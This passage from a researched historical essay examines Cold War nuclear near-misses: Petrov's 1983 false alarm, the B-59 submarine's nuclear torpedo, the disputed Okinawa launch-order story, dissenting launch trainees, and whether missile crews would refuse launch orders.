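The rules also pushed Petrov towards passing the alarm on. He told the BBC that they tied his decision to the computer readouts, and that every second he delayed used up the leadership's time. He said nobody would have criticized him for confirming the attack. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues, "professional soldiers" who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. Bruce Blair, who had met him, also thought Petrov's background made a difference, because nobody had conditioned him to tick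 boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

If Petrov was right about his colleagues, almost any other experienced officer on duty would have reported five launches to headquarters and confirmed them as real.

### Podvig's objection

Podvig agrees that Petrov made the right call and that his report helped others assess the alarm correctly. But he thinks it very unlikely that a different report would have led to war.

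The warning probably did not depend on Petrov, because it appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, before his assessment. Forden and colleagues note that, by Petrov's account, the General Staff seems to have been calling him for more information. Officers at any of the three command centres above his could also have rejected the alarm.

The General Staff had practice with false alarms, which reached it fairly regularly, according to Podvig. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet east ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, a practice trajectory for an American missile got into the live system in much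 the same way. Neither mistake set off the launch procedure.

In Podvig's view, even if everyone had believed the warning, Soviet forces would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. They could wait because they expected enough weapons to survive. An assumption in one Soviet document was that about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On this account, the worst likely result of a confirmation from Petrov was a preliminary command, because there were no missiles to cause the explosions needed for the next step.

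Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet major general, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar data before retaliating, and the radars would have shown nothing.

Podvig has also conceded that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing, and that Petrov could not have known either.

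### How well the objection holds

Sources disagree about whether higher command posts received an automatic warning that night. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the GlobalSecurity website, says that no false warning went out to them. Forden and colleagues thought it possible that the General Staff received one. If the list is right, Petrov had more say over what his superiors heard than Podvig allows. But officers at the three command centres above him would still have had to believe the warning.

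Those centres partly depended on Petrov, though. They could compare his report with the radars, but the radars could not have contradicted it for about the first 20 minutes. During that time, confirmation from the officer who knew the satellites best would have made the alarm more credible at every level. This seems to be the strongest remaining argument that his judgement mattered.

The plan to wait for explosions matters most, but the evidence for it is thin. Podvig now thinks that American categories shaped the wording of his 2001 book, whose chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* listed launch on warning as a main Soviet option. Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes since the 1960s, wrote in a copy of the book that the Russian term at issue meant a strike ordered after the first warheads had landed. His notes are good insider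 testimony, but they come from one man, and no published Soviet order confirms them.

Even so, a launch that night would have required several unlikely things to happen together. Officers at three levels would have had to believe that five missiles were the start of a nuclear war. Then Andropov, and probably the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, would have had to abandon their procedure and fire before anything landed, trusting satellites that had been in service for less than a year. Petrov very likely did not prevent a nuclear war, but he did make it less likely that an already frightened Soviet leadership would spend half an hour believing it was under attack, and perhaps unlock its launch system in response.

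### An engineer in the chair

Nobody gave Petrov an order to refuse, and it isn't clear that he broke his instructions. The BBC calls his decision a dereliction of duty, but Forden and colleagues say his centre's job was to check satellite warnings before passing them on, which is what he did.

Petrov credited his civilian education for his doubts about the alarm and thought that ordinary officers would have failed. This makes him awkward evidence that officers are cautious. If he was right, a typical Soviet warning officer was a poor safeguard against a false alarm, and the world was lucky that Petrov was on shift.

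Petrov may have been too hard on his colleagues. He could not know what they would have done, and he had served in the military for 26 years himself. Podvig describes a case from the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake. A stray order is easier to doubt than a screen showing missiles in flight, but these were professional soldiers and nearly all of them questioned the order. Warning operators also knew that their equipment was unreliable. Petrov's work on the software probably made him quicker to doubt it and better able to defend that doubt, but he was probably not the only officer who could have done so.

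### Afterwards

Petrov recalled that General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, praised him at first, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), but the Associated Press reported that his commander had not supported him. RFE/RL adds that his superiors promised him a reward, which never came. Investigators pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened, and he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He believed they were looking for a scapegoat, since blaming him was easier than admitting that the satellites had gone into service too early. He said in 2004 that "someone would have had to take the rap" if he had been decorated.

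His superiors moved him to another post. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown. For ten years he kept quiet about the alarm, which he thought shameful for the Soviet army, until Votintsev made it public after the Soviet Union collapsed. Foreign prizes and a film followed. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* includes a photograph of him visiting Delta-01, a former Minuteman launch control site in South Dakota, in May 2007. He said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism. He died at home in Fryazino, outside Moscow, on 19 May 2017, and the press did not notice until September.

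## What stopped the nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59?

Unlike Petrov, Valentin Savitsky had a weapon to fire. He commanded the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, and it had lost touch with Moscow. In the familiar version, Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused his consent. The story comes from former Soviet officers who spoke publicly more than 30 years later, and they disagree about where Savitsky gave his order, how far it got and what stopped it.

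### The hunt

The crisis began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop further shipments. By then, four Soviet diesel submarines were in the western Atlantic, under orders to sail to the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 21 ordinary torpedoes and, unknown to the Americans, one with a nuclear warhead. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), which compares Russian recollections with American naval records, puts the warhead at 15 kilotons, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

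A diesel submarine runs on batteries underwater and has to surface, or raise an air pipe, to recharge them. The Soviet boats were built for cold seas, so their batteries charged slowly in the warm water off Cuba, and American patrols kept forcing them to dive before they had finished recharging. On 27 October aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found B-59, and then helicopters and three destroyers joined the hunt. They dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal the submarine to surface.

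Washington had explained this signal to the Soviet government a few days earlier. Drent thinks Savitsky received the explanation in one of Moscow's radio broadcasts to submarines. But according to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said in interviews that the explanation never reached them. If they were right, Savitsky had no way to know that the explosions were a signal and not an attack.

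Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board, described the conditions in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, a translated account from the National Security Archive. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room. Only the emergency lights worked. Carbon dioxide had built up so much that duty officers fainted one after another. The explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. Savitsky could not reach the General Staff, and the submarines got most of their news from American public radio.

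### What the captain was allowed to do

Nobody has published the orders that governed the nuclear torpedo, and accounts of them conflict. Alexander Mozgovoi, a Russian military journalist who interviewed 17 veteran submarine officers, wrote that the captains could use it only on a special order from the defence minister. Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer, wrote that admirals told the captains they could also use it if the Americans attacked. Drent finds this less credible because Huchthausen presents it in invented dialogue and a captain in the same book later opens secret instructions that match Mozgovoi's version. But the National Security Archive also reports spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

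Both could be true, since a captain might have carried a strict written order and remembered a looser spoken one. *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997) quotes a written rule from the battle instructions, but that rule does not settle the matter because it covers only conventional weapons. It let a captain fire those on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or after an armed attack on the submarine.

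Savitsky could not have fired the nuclear torpedo alone. Each such torpedo had its own officer, who slept beside it, held the only keys and had to prepare it for use, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*. After an order to make it ready, some steps still remained before a launch.

### Five witnesses

Savitsky had died by the time the story came out. Of the five other officers who have described what happened, only Arkhipov was with him on the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers direct a surfaced submarine.

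| Witness | Position in October 1962 | On the conning tower with Savitsky? | When he gave his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Head of B-59's radio-intercept team | No | 1995 and 2002 |
| Vasily Arkhipov | Chief of staff of the submarine brigade, travelling on B-59 | Yes | 1997 |
| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of another submarine, B-4 | No, he was not on B-59 | 2012 |
| Anatoly Leonenko | Officer in charge of B-59's torpedo tubes | No | After Orlov |
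| Viktor Mikhailov | Head of B-59's navigation group | No | After Orlov |

In Orlov's account, B-59 was still underwater after about four hours of explosions when a stronger blast convinced the crew they were finished. Savitsky, exhausted and furious, told the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. He shouted that war might already have started above them and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then calmed himself down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not say what either man advised.

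Arkhipov spoke at a conference in Moscow in October 1997, two years after Mozgovoi had published Orlov's story in a newspaper. The article angered him, and he considered it part of a campaign to defame the Soviet armed forces. To explain why the submarine had not used its weapons, he described what happened after B-59 surfaced that night. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, switched on searchlights and fired their cannons. Arkhipov said Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively, without contemplation", and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. "That is war," he said. But the searchlights had blinded Savitsky, so he could not give orders, and when he could see again it was clear that the plane was firing to one side.

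Arkhipov mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when he complained about the article's headline, and he said nothing about his own role. The National Security Archive (2022) reads his hypothetical as implicit confirmation that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo. That seems fair, since Arkhipov had no other obvious reason to bring up an emergency dive when asked about weapons, but it is still an interpretation of what he left out while angry.

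Ketov gave a much more direct account in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive's Russia specialist. He said Savitsky believed war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the preparation of torpedo number one, the nuclear one. But a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow ladder, so Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the command never reached the torpedo officer.

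English readers know Leonenko and Mikhailov mainly through *Nuclear Folly*, Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis. According to Peace News's summary of their evidence, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared twice, once underwater and again after surfacing. The second time, he went down to the control room and gave the order there. The signalman then got stuck behind him with his searchlight, which kept Arkhipov on the tower long enough to read a message from the American destroyer *Cony*. Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations, and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors.

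Ketov and Leonenko disagree about whether the order got through. Ketov says it never left the tower, but in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy, Leonenko passes it on with the words "Prepare the equipment for firing!" Leonenko is the better witness here because he was on board and the order would have come to him. Ketov was commanding a different submarine and must have learned the story from others.

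The two-order version also explains why Orlov and Ketov put the order in different places. But the accounts are not five separate confirmations. Ketov was in the audience for Arkhipov's talk in 1997, and Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts appeared after Orlov's had made the submarine famous. All three men could have filled gaps in their memories with what they had heard or read.

### Gunfire or flashbulbs

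All the accounts of the second order depend on American aircraft having alarmed Savitsky, and there is other evidence about what the aircraft did. Soviet officers reported about 300 shots over 12 passes. Drent rejects the claim in Mozgovoi's book that the carrier's Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because Trackers had no machine guns and their crews' reports do not mention firing. American records do confirm that aircraft made low photographic runs with bright lights.

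Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign who handled the *Cony*'s signals, remembered a different aircraft, a Neptune patrol plane. He said it dropped incendiary devices to trigger its cameras, causing blinding flashes over the submarine. From the tower, the devices could easily have looked and sounded like cannon fire. The *Cony*'s captain, William Morgan, then had Slaughter send an apology by signal lamp, and this was the message Arkhipov read. If Slaughter's account is right, nobody had fired at B-59, but Savitsky had some reason to think somebody had.

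### The three-man vote

The best-known part of the story has the least support. It reached a wide audience in October 2002, when former officials and sailors met in Havana for the crisis's 40th anniversary. In the Washington Post article *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, Sullivan reported Orlov's claim that the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo only if three officers approved, and that two wanted to shoot and the third said no. Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

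In Orlov's account, published in a book the same year, Savitsky consults two colleagues and then makes the decision himself, without a vote. Perhaps Orlov told the story differently in Havana, or perhaps the consultation turned into a vote as reporters retold it.

Later writers explain the rule differently. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual explanation, that every captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, but warns that the details are controversial. In other accounts, the rule normally required two officers, the captain and the political officer, and Arkhipov became the third only because he was chief of staff. Nuclear analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), described a private pact among the three officers, rather than an official rule, to vote if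 they could not reach Moscow. Krepon also warned that oral histories are only as reliable as the memories behind them, and noted in a later review that Plokhy "does not confirm the vote".

Savranskaya, who has interviewed several of the submariners, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. Such a requirement may have existed, but no written version has been found, and it does not fit easily with Mozgovoi's claim that only the defence minister could release the weapon. None of the five witnesses' detailed accounts shows Maslennikov voting to fire. The evidence supports the claims that Savitsky talked to Arkhipov before surfacing and that Arkhipov probably stopped him a second time on the tower.

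Arkhipov's authority was also less clear than many retellings suggest. The fleet's own report on the voyage, USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters' *About participation of submarines* (1962), lists Vasili Agafonov as the brigade's commander and Arkhipov as chief of staff, with the same rank as Savitsky, captain second rank. Peace News instead calls Arkhipov the overall commander of the four submarines and Savitsky's superior. As a senior staff officer, Arkhipov could expect Savitsky to listen to him, but it is unclear whether he could have overruled the captain aboard B-59.

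### What the documents leave out

The report from Northern Fleet headquarters dates from about December 1962, soon after the submarines came home. It includes the searchlights, the 12 passes over B-59 and the 300 shots, but nothing about an order to prepare a nuclear torpedo. It closely resembles a draft that the submarine commanders prepared that month before briefing the leadership in Moscow, and may be that draft. The National Security Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the draft. Because the draft doesn't mention the torpedo order, the Archive concludes that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret.

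The officers certainly had a motive to leave a call for the nuclear torpedo out of their report. A captain who had made one without orders could expect to lose his career, and his colleagues might well have protected him. But the report would look the same if Savitsky had only shouted in anger, or if later storytellers had exaggerated what he said, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

The historian Sergey Radchenko, one of the more sceptical writers on the episode, calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war resulting from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". In Meduza's interview *Closer now than ever* (2024), he said he had hoped that the files on the crisis that the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 would mention Arkhipov.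 They did not, but he said this proves nothing, since a report from the submarine could still exist.

Radchenko also said that historians have only a piece of oral history that Savranskaya unearthed. This understates the evidence, because Mozgovoi published Orlov's account first and two more officers from B-59 have since supported parts of it. But Radchenko is right that all of it is testimony given decades later. Komarov (2022), a Russian writer on the submarines, similarly argues in *Podvodniki v Karibskom krizise* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis") that the participants saw only their own part of the events and that their memories lack supporting documents. Historians can use American ships' logs to check when B-59 surfaced and what signals it exchanged, but not what Savitsky said inside it.

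Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo at least once, since Leonenko was in a position to know. It's much harder to say how close he came to firing it. He changed his mind within minutes each time, and nobody describes the officer in charge of the torpedo turning a key.

### Two captains of the same rank

Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) repeats the popular version in its title, but the torpedo was Savitsky's, not Arkhipov's, and nobody ordered Arkhipov to fire it. If anyone declined to use his authority, it was Savitsky, who may have believed he was allowed to fire, and who backed down after Arkhipov talked to him.

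Arkhipov, often cited by people who think officers are the safer check on escalation, had to restrain another officer. Both were submariners of the same rank who had gone through the same heat, explosions and lack of news. No political leader could have stepped in, because B-59 was out of contact. The leaders played their part earlier, when Moscow sent nuclear torpedoes to sea under rules that the captains' colleagues remember differently, and when Washington approved the explosive signals. Kennedy had been deeply worried about the signals, according to his brother Robert, who watched him during the discussion.

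At least one other captain faced pressure similar to Savitsky's. According to Huchthausen, an American sailor aimed a gun at B-130, another of the four submarines, as it surfaced, and its captain prepared to fire torpedoes in response, though not necessarily the nuclear one. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that the conditions might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once, but none of the four submarines fired.

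Temperament may explain why Arkhipov stayed calmer than Savitsky, but Arkhipov also had better information. By Leonenko's account, Savitsky had gone below believing he was under attack, while Arkhipov was still on the tower because a stuck signalman was blocking the ladder. From there he could see the Americans signaling an apology by lamp. If the ladder had been clear, both men might have been below when the apology came.

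## Has any officer refused an order to launch?

Petrov and Savitsky never received launch orders, so neither could have refused one. Historians have not documented any case of an American or Soviet officer refusing a launch order that had passed its code checks. John Bordne, a former American airman, says he watched his captain refuse such an order on Okinawa during the Cuban missile crisis, but men who served in the same squadron say it never happened.

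### Okinawa, October 1962

In 1962, the United States governed the Japanese island of Okinawa and kept Mace B nuclear cruise missiles there. The missiles had a range of about 1,400 miles, and each carried a warhead roughly 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Bordne was a young mechanic on a crew under Captain William Bassett, who was responsible for four of the missiles.

*The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives the fullest version of the story. Aaron Tovish worked for Mayors for Peace, a network of cities that campaigns against nuclear weapons. He interviewed Bordne for three hours and read a chapter of his unpublished memoir. By Bordne's account, it was a few hours after midnight on 28 October, still 27 October off Cuba, where the Americans were hunting B-59. The island's missile operations centre broadcast its usual time check and weather report, followed by a string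 of code. Normally the first part of the code did not match the one the crews held. This time the first two parts matched, so Bassett opened a sealed pouch to check the third. It matched too, which meant he had an order to launch all four missiles.

Bassett was suspicious because the crews were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest of five alert levels, and he expected a launch order only at DEFCON 1. The crew wondered whether an attack had already begun and commanders had skipped a step, but they had felt no explosions. Then Bassett read out the targets, and three of the four were not in Russia. The crew could not see why a war with the Soviet Union would involve other countries. Bassett kept the doors shut on those three missiles, opened the fourth door a crack, and asked the operations centre to repeat its message, pretending he had not heard it clearly. The major on duty read out the same order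 again.

At another launch centre, where all the targets were in Russia, a lieutenant told his crew to go ahead with the launch. Bassett told a second officer at that site to send two armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authorization. Bordne then remarked that the major had sounded oddly bored for someone starting a nuclear war. Bassett telephoned the major and told him either to raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or to cancel the launch. The major broadcast an order to stand down. Bordne says the Air Force later court-martialled the major and made him retire.

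Bordne is the only person who has told this story from memory, and Bassett died in 2011. Ota (2015) first reported it for the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, and wrote that a second veteran had confirmed it anonymously. The American military newspaper Stars and Stripes found that man and interviewed him for *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. He said he had been in the power room and missed the conversation, and that he knew nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him, six months or a year before the interview.

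Six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis also disputed the story. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, was on a team that checked the launch crews' work. He remembered a briefing about Cuba and three alerts on his shift that day, but nothing like a launch order, and he said his team would have been "neck-deep" in any inquiry. Another, Bill Horn, told Ota not to publish. The Air Force said its historians found no record of the incident.

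By his own account, Bordne heard only Bassett's end of the telephone calls, so the most dramatic part of his story, about the lieutenant and the armed men, is second-hand. That part may also be a later addition. George Mindling, a former Mace technician who had corresponded with Bordne while writing a history of the missiles, recalls in *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025) that the version he had first heard several years earlier included no armed men and no half-open doors. Mindling thought the doors made the story even less believable, because they weighed about 100 tons and nobody could have moved them by hand.

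Mindling also consulted Carlo Croce, a Mace launch officer on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966. Croce said that crews received no codes in the middle of a shift, had no pouches or launch keys, and did not know their missiles' targets. The last point seriously weakens Bordne's account, in which the target list was one of the crew's main reasons for doubting the order. Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, and the procedures might have changed by then. But Dave Cooper, who maintained missile engines in Bordne's squadron in 1962, also told Stars and Stripes that Bordne could not have known the targets.

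The alert level also casts doubt on the account. The Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 during the crisis, but it did not control the missiles on Okinawa, and Mindling found no record that the Pacific forces went to DEFCON 2 as well. He adds that the Mace missiles were on quick-reaction alert at every DEFCON level. If he is right, the rule that made Bassett suspicious may not have applied to his missiles.

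The best argument for taking Bordne seriously is that mistaken launch orders have happened. In an email printed with Tovish's article, Bruce Blair called the story plausible and described two such mistakes. During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s, the Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. Blair knew of this because commanders briefed Minuteman crews on it soon afterwards. But both messages apparently failed the code check, so the crews had a technical reason to ignore them and did not have to refuse anything. Bordne, however, says his crew's codes all matched.

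Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that the lack of any mention in the squadron's records would not disprove the story, since the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events. That is fair, but a cover-up would have had to include a court martial and the launch officers from several sites. Bordne also told Joe Perkins, who ran a veterans' association for tactical missile crews, that the Air Force had approved his whole memoir for publication. That approval would mean reviewers found nothing secret in it, not that they had checked whether it was true.

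Mindling thinks something unusual may still have happened that night, and Larry Havemann, who had the same job as Bordne, suggested that someone might have misinterpreted a message. A story about a misread message that grew over 50 years fits the evidence better than an authenticated order to fire up to 32 missiles.

If the story is true, Bassett refused a launch order in the strict sense, and he is the only officer known to have done so. But his refusal was conditional, because he asked the major to either confirm the order properly or withdraw it. The story also would not show that officers in general are cautious, since the major sent the order twice and the lieutenant was ready to obey it until Bassett threatened to have him shot.

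### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In 1973, when the Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs, he trained as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California because he wanted to stay on the front line. He was satisfied with the safeguards on the crews, but when a class discussed a pre-emptive strike, he noticed that nobody had explained what safeguards applied to the president. After class, he asked the instructor, who told him to put the question in writing.

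Hering read parts of his letter aloud in Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017). He wrote that he had some doubt whether he might one day have to launch on an "invalid, unlawful order". He said that he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgement, which health, personality and politics might affect.

People usually remember Hering's question as how a crew could know that an order came from a sane president. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum words it that way in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), where he also quotes Hering's lawyer worrying about a president who had gone "berserk". At the time, however, FAS's *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that Hering had asked how crews could be sure that an order was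 properly authorized. Hering's letter is closer to Rosenbaum's version because it is about the president's judgement, not forged messages, though the passages he read on air do not mention sanity.

The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no need to know the answer. By Hering's account, an officer hearing his case offered to tear up the letter and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer. He then asked for a different posting. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, stopped his flight pay, took away his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from work with nuclear weapons. After he used up his appeals, it retired him, and he became a long-haul truck driver.

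The Air Force argued that Hering could not give a straight answer. General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command in the mid-1970s, wrote that Hering had said several times that he would turn his key, but each time had added a condition, such as that he thought the order legal or the launch morally necessary. When Radiolab read Hering this statement, he said it was false and that he had never used those words. Hering's letter partly supports him, because it expresses a troubled conscience but sets no condition on turning the key. But Dougherty was describing the hearings, where Hering may have said more.

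Hering never served on a launch crew or received a launch order, so he did not refuse one. His case shows how little doubt the Air Force would accept from someone who might hold a launch key. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, gave Radiolab the usual justification, that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the other side believes the crews will respond. The Federation of American Scientists took the opposite view in 1975, arguing that a trainee who lacked the sense to ask Hering's question was unfit to be an officer.

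### Perroots and Able Archer

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland were raising their readiness. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised against it because he thought the evidence was too weak, and Minter left the alert level unchanged. The exercise ended and the Soviet units stood down.

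Perroots advised Minter not to escalate. Neither man refused a launch order, because there was none. If American aircraft had gone on alert during an exercise that practiced nuclear release, Soviet commanders might have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. How dangerous that would have been depends on how frightened the Soviet leaders were, which historians still dispute.

Perroots later became less sure that he had judged the situation well, after learning that some Soviet units had been preparing nuclear weapons. He said he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. When he retired in 1989, he wrote a letter complaining that the intelligence agencies had not taken the episode seriously enough. In 1990, a board that advised the president on intelligence called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots may have been calm because he did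 not know about the Soviet preparations, whereas Arkhipov was calmer than Savitsky on B-59 partly because he could see more.

### Choosing people who will turn the key

The rarity of refusals might mean that launch crews would obey a real order, or only that they have never received one. The way the Air Force chooses and trains them suggests that most would obey.

Steve Jonak left missile training because of a statement he had to sign. He later taught maths in Missouri, where a school newspaper, The Kirkwood Call, published an interview with him, *They did what* (2011). According to the interview, trainees spent their first days watching classified films of what nuclear weapons do. They then signed a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, they would launch a nuclear weapon on a valid order from the president. Anyone who refused went home and found another career. At the end of the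 course, trainees had to sign a second statement without the words "to the best of my knowledge".

Jonak was top of his class and two weeks from graduating when he decided that he could not sign the document. He called an officer about it from several pay phones so that nobody could trace him. The officer knew immediately which document he meant, which suggests that Jonak was not the first to hesitate. The Air Force sent him to a chaplain, psychiatrists and a lawyer, and after about eight months gave him an honourable discharge, with a letter saying that his influence would be "better left to the civilian populace". This is Jonak's own recollection, and he tells it as a funny story. But it resembles Hering's case, because the Air Force removed both men before they went on duty. Selection like this makes a refusal on duty less likely, so the lack of refusals is poor evidence about how officers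 in general would behave.

Those who stay in training drill extensively. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an appendix to a book on the Minuteman, describes two to three months at Vandenberg with 25 to 30 simulator sessions. Trainees practise everything from reporting a fault at a silo to launching a whole squadron's missiles. After another month or two at their own base, they take a simulator test, and their commander certifies that they are fit to carry out war orders. Blair, who trained at about the same time as Hering, told Radiolab that the crews "were conditioned almost like a Pavlovian dog".

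The design of the orders also gives crews little to object to. Bordne's crew supposedly began to doubt their order when they read a list of target countries. A Minuteman crew can check each missile's target every day, but they see only a target number, a launch delay and an attack option number. Generals have said publicly that officers may refuse an illegal order, but those numbers don't help them recognise one.

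In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, Alex Wellerstein (2017) cites a 2015 Air Force manual as a further reason to expect officers to obey. The manual describes the decision to use nuclear weapons as always political and never military, which leaves officers little room to judge it themselves. Wellerstein thinks the military would find some way to avoid carrying out an obviously mad order, but he is much less confident about a merely rash one.

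Officers who pass training then come under the personnel reliability programme, the screen against rogue and reluctant officers that Wiese described. It covers everyone who works with nuclear weapons and mostly concerns everyday fitness for duty. A death in the family, bad debts or a prescription that causes drowsiness can take an officer off duty, often temporarily and without a mark on their record. Officers must also report worrying behaviour by their colleagues. Between 1975 and 1990, the American armed forces removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the people in the programme each year, often for drug or alcohol abuse. The totals include guards and maintenance workers as well as launch crews, so they do not show how many officers lost their posts for doubting that they would fire.

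Crews have failed in more ordinary ways. In July 2008, three officers in North Dakota fell asleep while responsible for launch-code devices. The codes were out of date, but the Air Force discharged all three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A much larger scandal followed in January 2014, when the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of its inquiry that March, it had identified 100 crew members as possibly involved and cleared nine of them. It removed nine mid-level commanders, the head of the missile wing resigned, and dozens of junior officers faced discipline. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but investigators found that officers thought they needed perfect scores to win promotion. The cheating made the scores a poor guide to how well crews knew their jobs, but cheating on a test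 about procedures does not make an officer less likely to turn a launch key.

### The 22 per cent

Many people think that in the 1970s the Air Force tested whether crews would launch by sending them an order they believed was real, and that a large share of the crews failed to turn their keys. The story closely matches the opening of the film *WarGames* (1983), in which one of two officers in a launch centre will not turn his key and the order turns out to be a secret test. According to a synopsis on the film website TrailerAddict, 22 per cent of crews in the film failed to launch, so the military handed the job to a computer.

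In *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, someone asked whether there was any truth to a version of the story in which up to a third of crews refused to launch during a test. Nobody could offer a date, a document or a witness. One person suggested *WarGames* as the source, and others remembered something similar in Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, which includes an invented study of whether married or unmarried men make better decisions about nuclear weapons. The man who asked concluded that the test had probably never happened. The figure seems to have no support outside fiction.

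There are also practical reasons to doubt that anyone ran such a test. A former Air Force officer in the same discussion, who had trained to drop nuclear bombs from aircraft, said that anything resembling a real launch order would have taken place in a simulator, because even a tiny chance of launching a real missile would have been too great a risk. Another participant pointed out that the Air Force would have needed a secret and perfectly reliable way to block the launch from outside. Even in routine checks of the command that arms Minuteman missiles, crews use a test code that cannot arm them. The launch switch also has a tamper-proof seal that breaks when someone uses the switch, and each new crew inspects the seals when it comes on duty. A surprise test on real equipment would have broken seals across the missile fields, and many officers would have known about it.

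In the mid-1970s, a combat-alert order was sent to Soviet command centres by accident, and only one obeyed it. This was the closest thing to an unannounced test, and it shows that drilled officers can doubt a message that makes no sense to them. But the order was to get ready, not to fire, and the incident does not show how officers would respond to a launch order in a real crisis, when it would make sense.

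### Five crews and two votes

Even if the film was right and about a fifth of crews would refuse, this would make almost no difference in a Minuteman squadron, because votes from any two of its five launch centres are enough to launch all 50 missiles.

If each crew independently refuses half the time, there are 32 equally likely combinations of votes and refusals. Nobody votes to launch in one of them, and exactly one crew does in five. The missiles stay in their silos in those six cases and launch in the other 26, or 81 per cent of the time.

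For a refusal rate of *r*, the chance that no crew votes to launch is *r*⁵ and the chance that exactly one does is 5(1 − *r*)*r*⁴. If *r* is 20 per cent, these are 0.03 per cent and 0.64 per cent, so the squadron launches more than 99 per cent of the time. The third column of the table gives the result if the five crews always make the same choice.

| Share of crews that refuse | Chance of launch if crews decide independently | Chance of launch if all five always agree |
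|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.3% | 80% |
| 22% (the figure in *WarGames*) | 99.0% | 78% |
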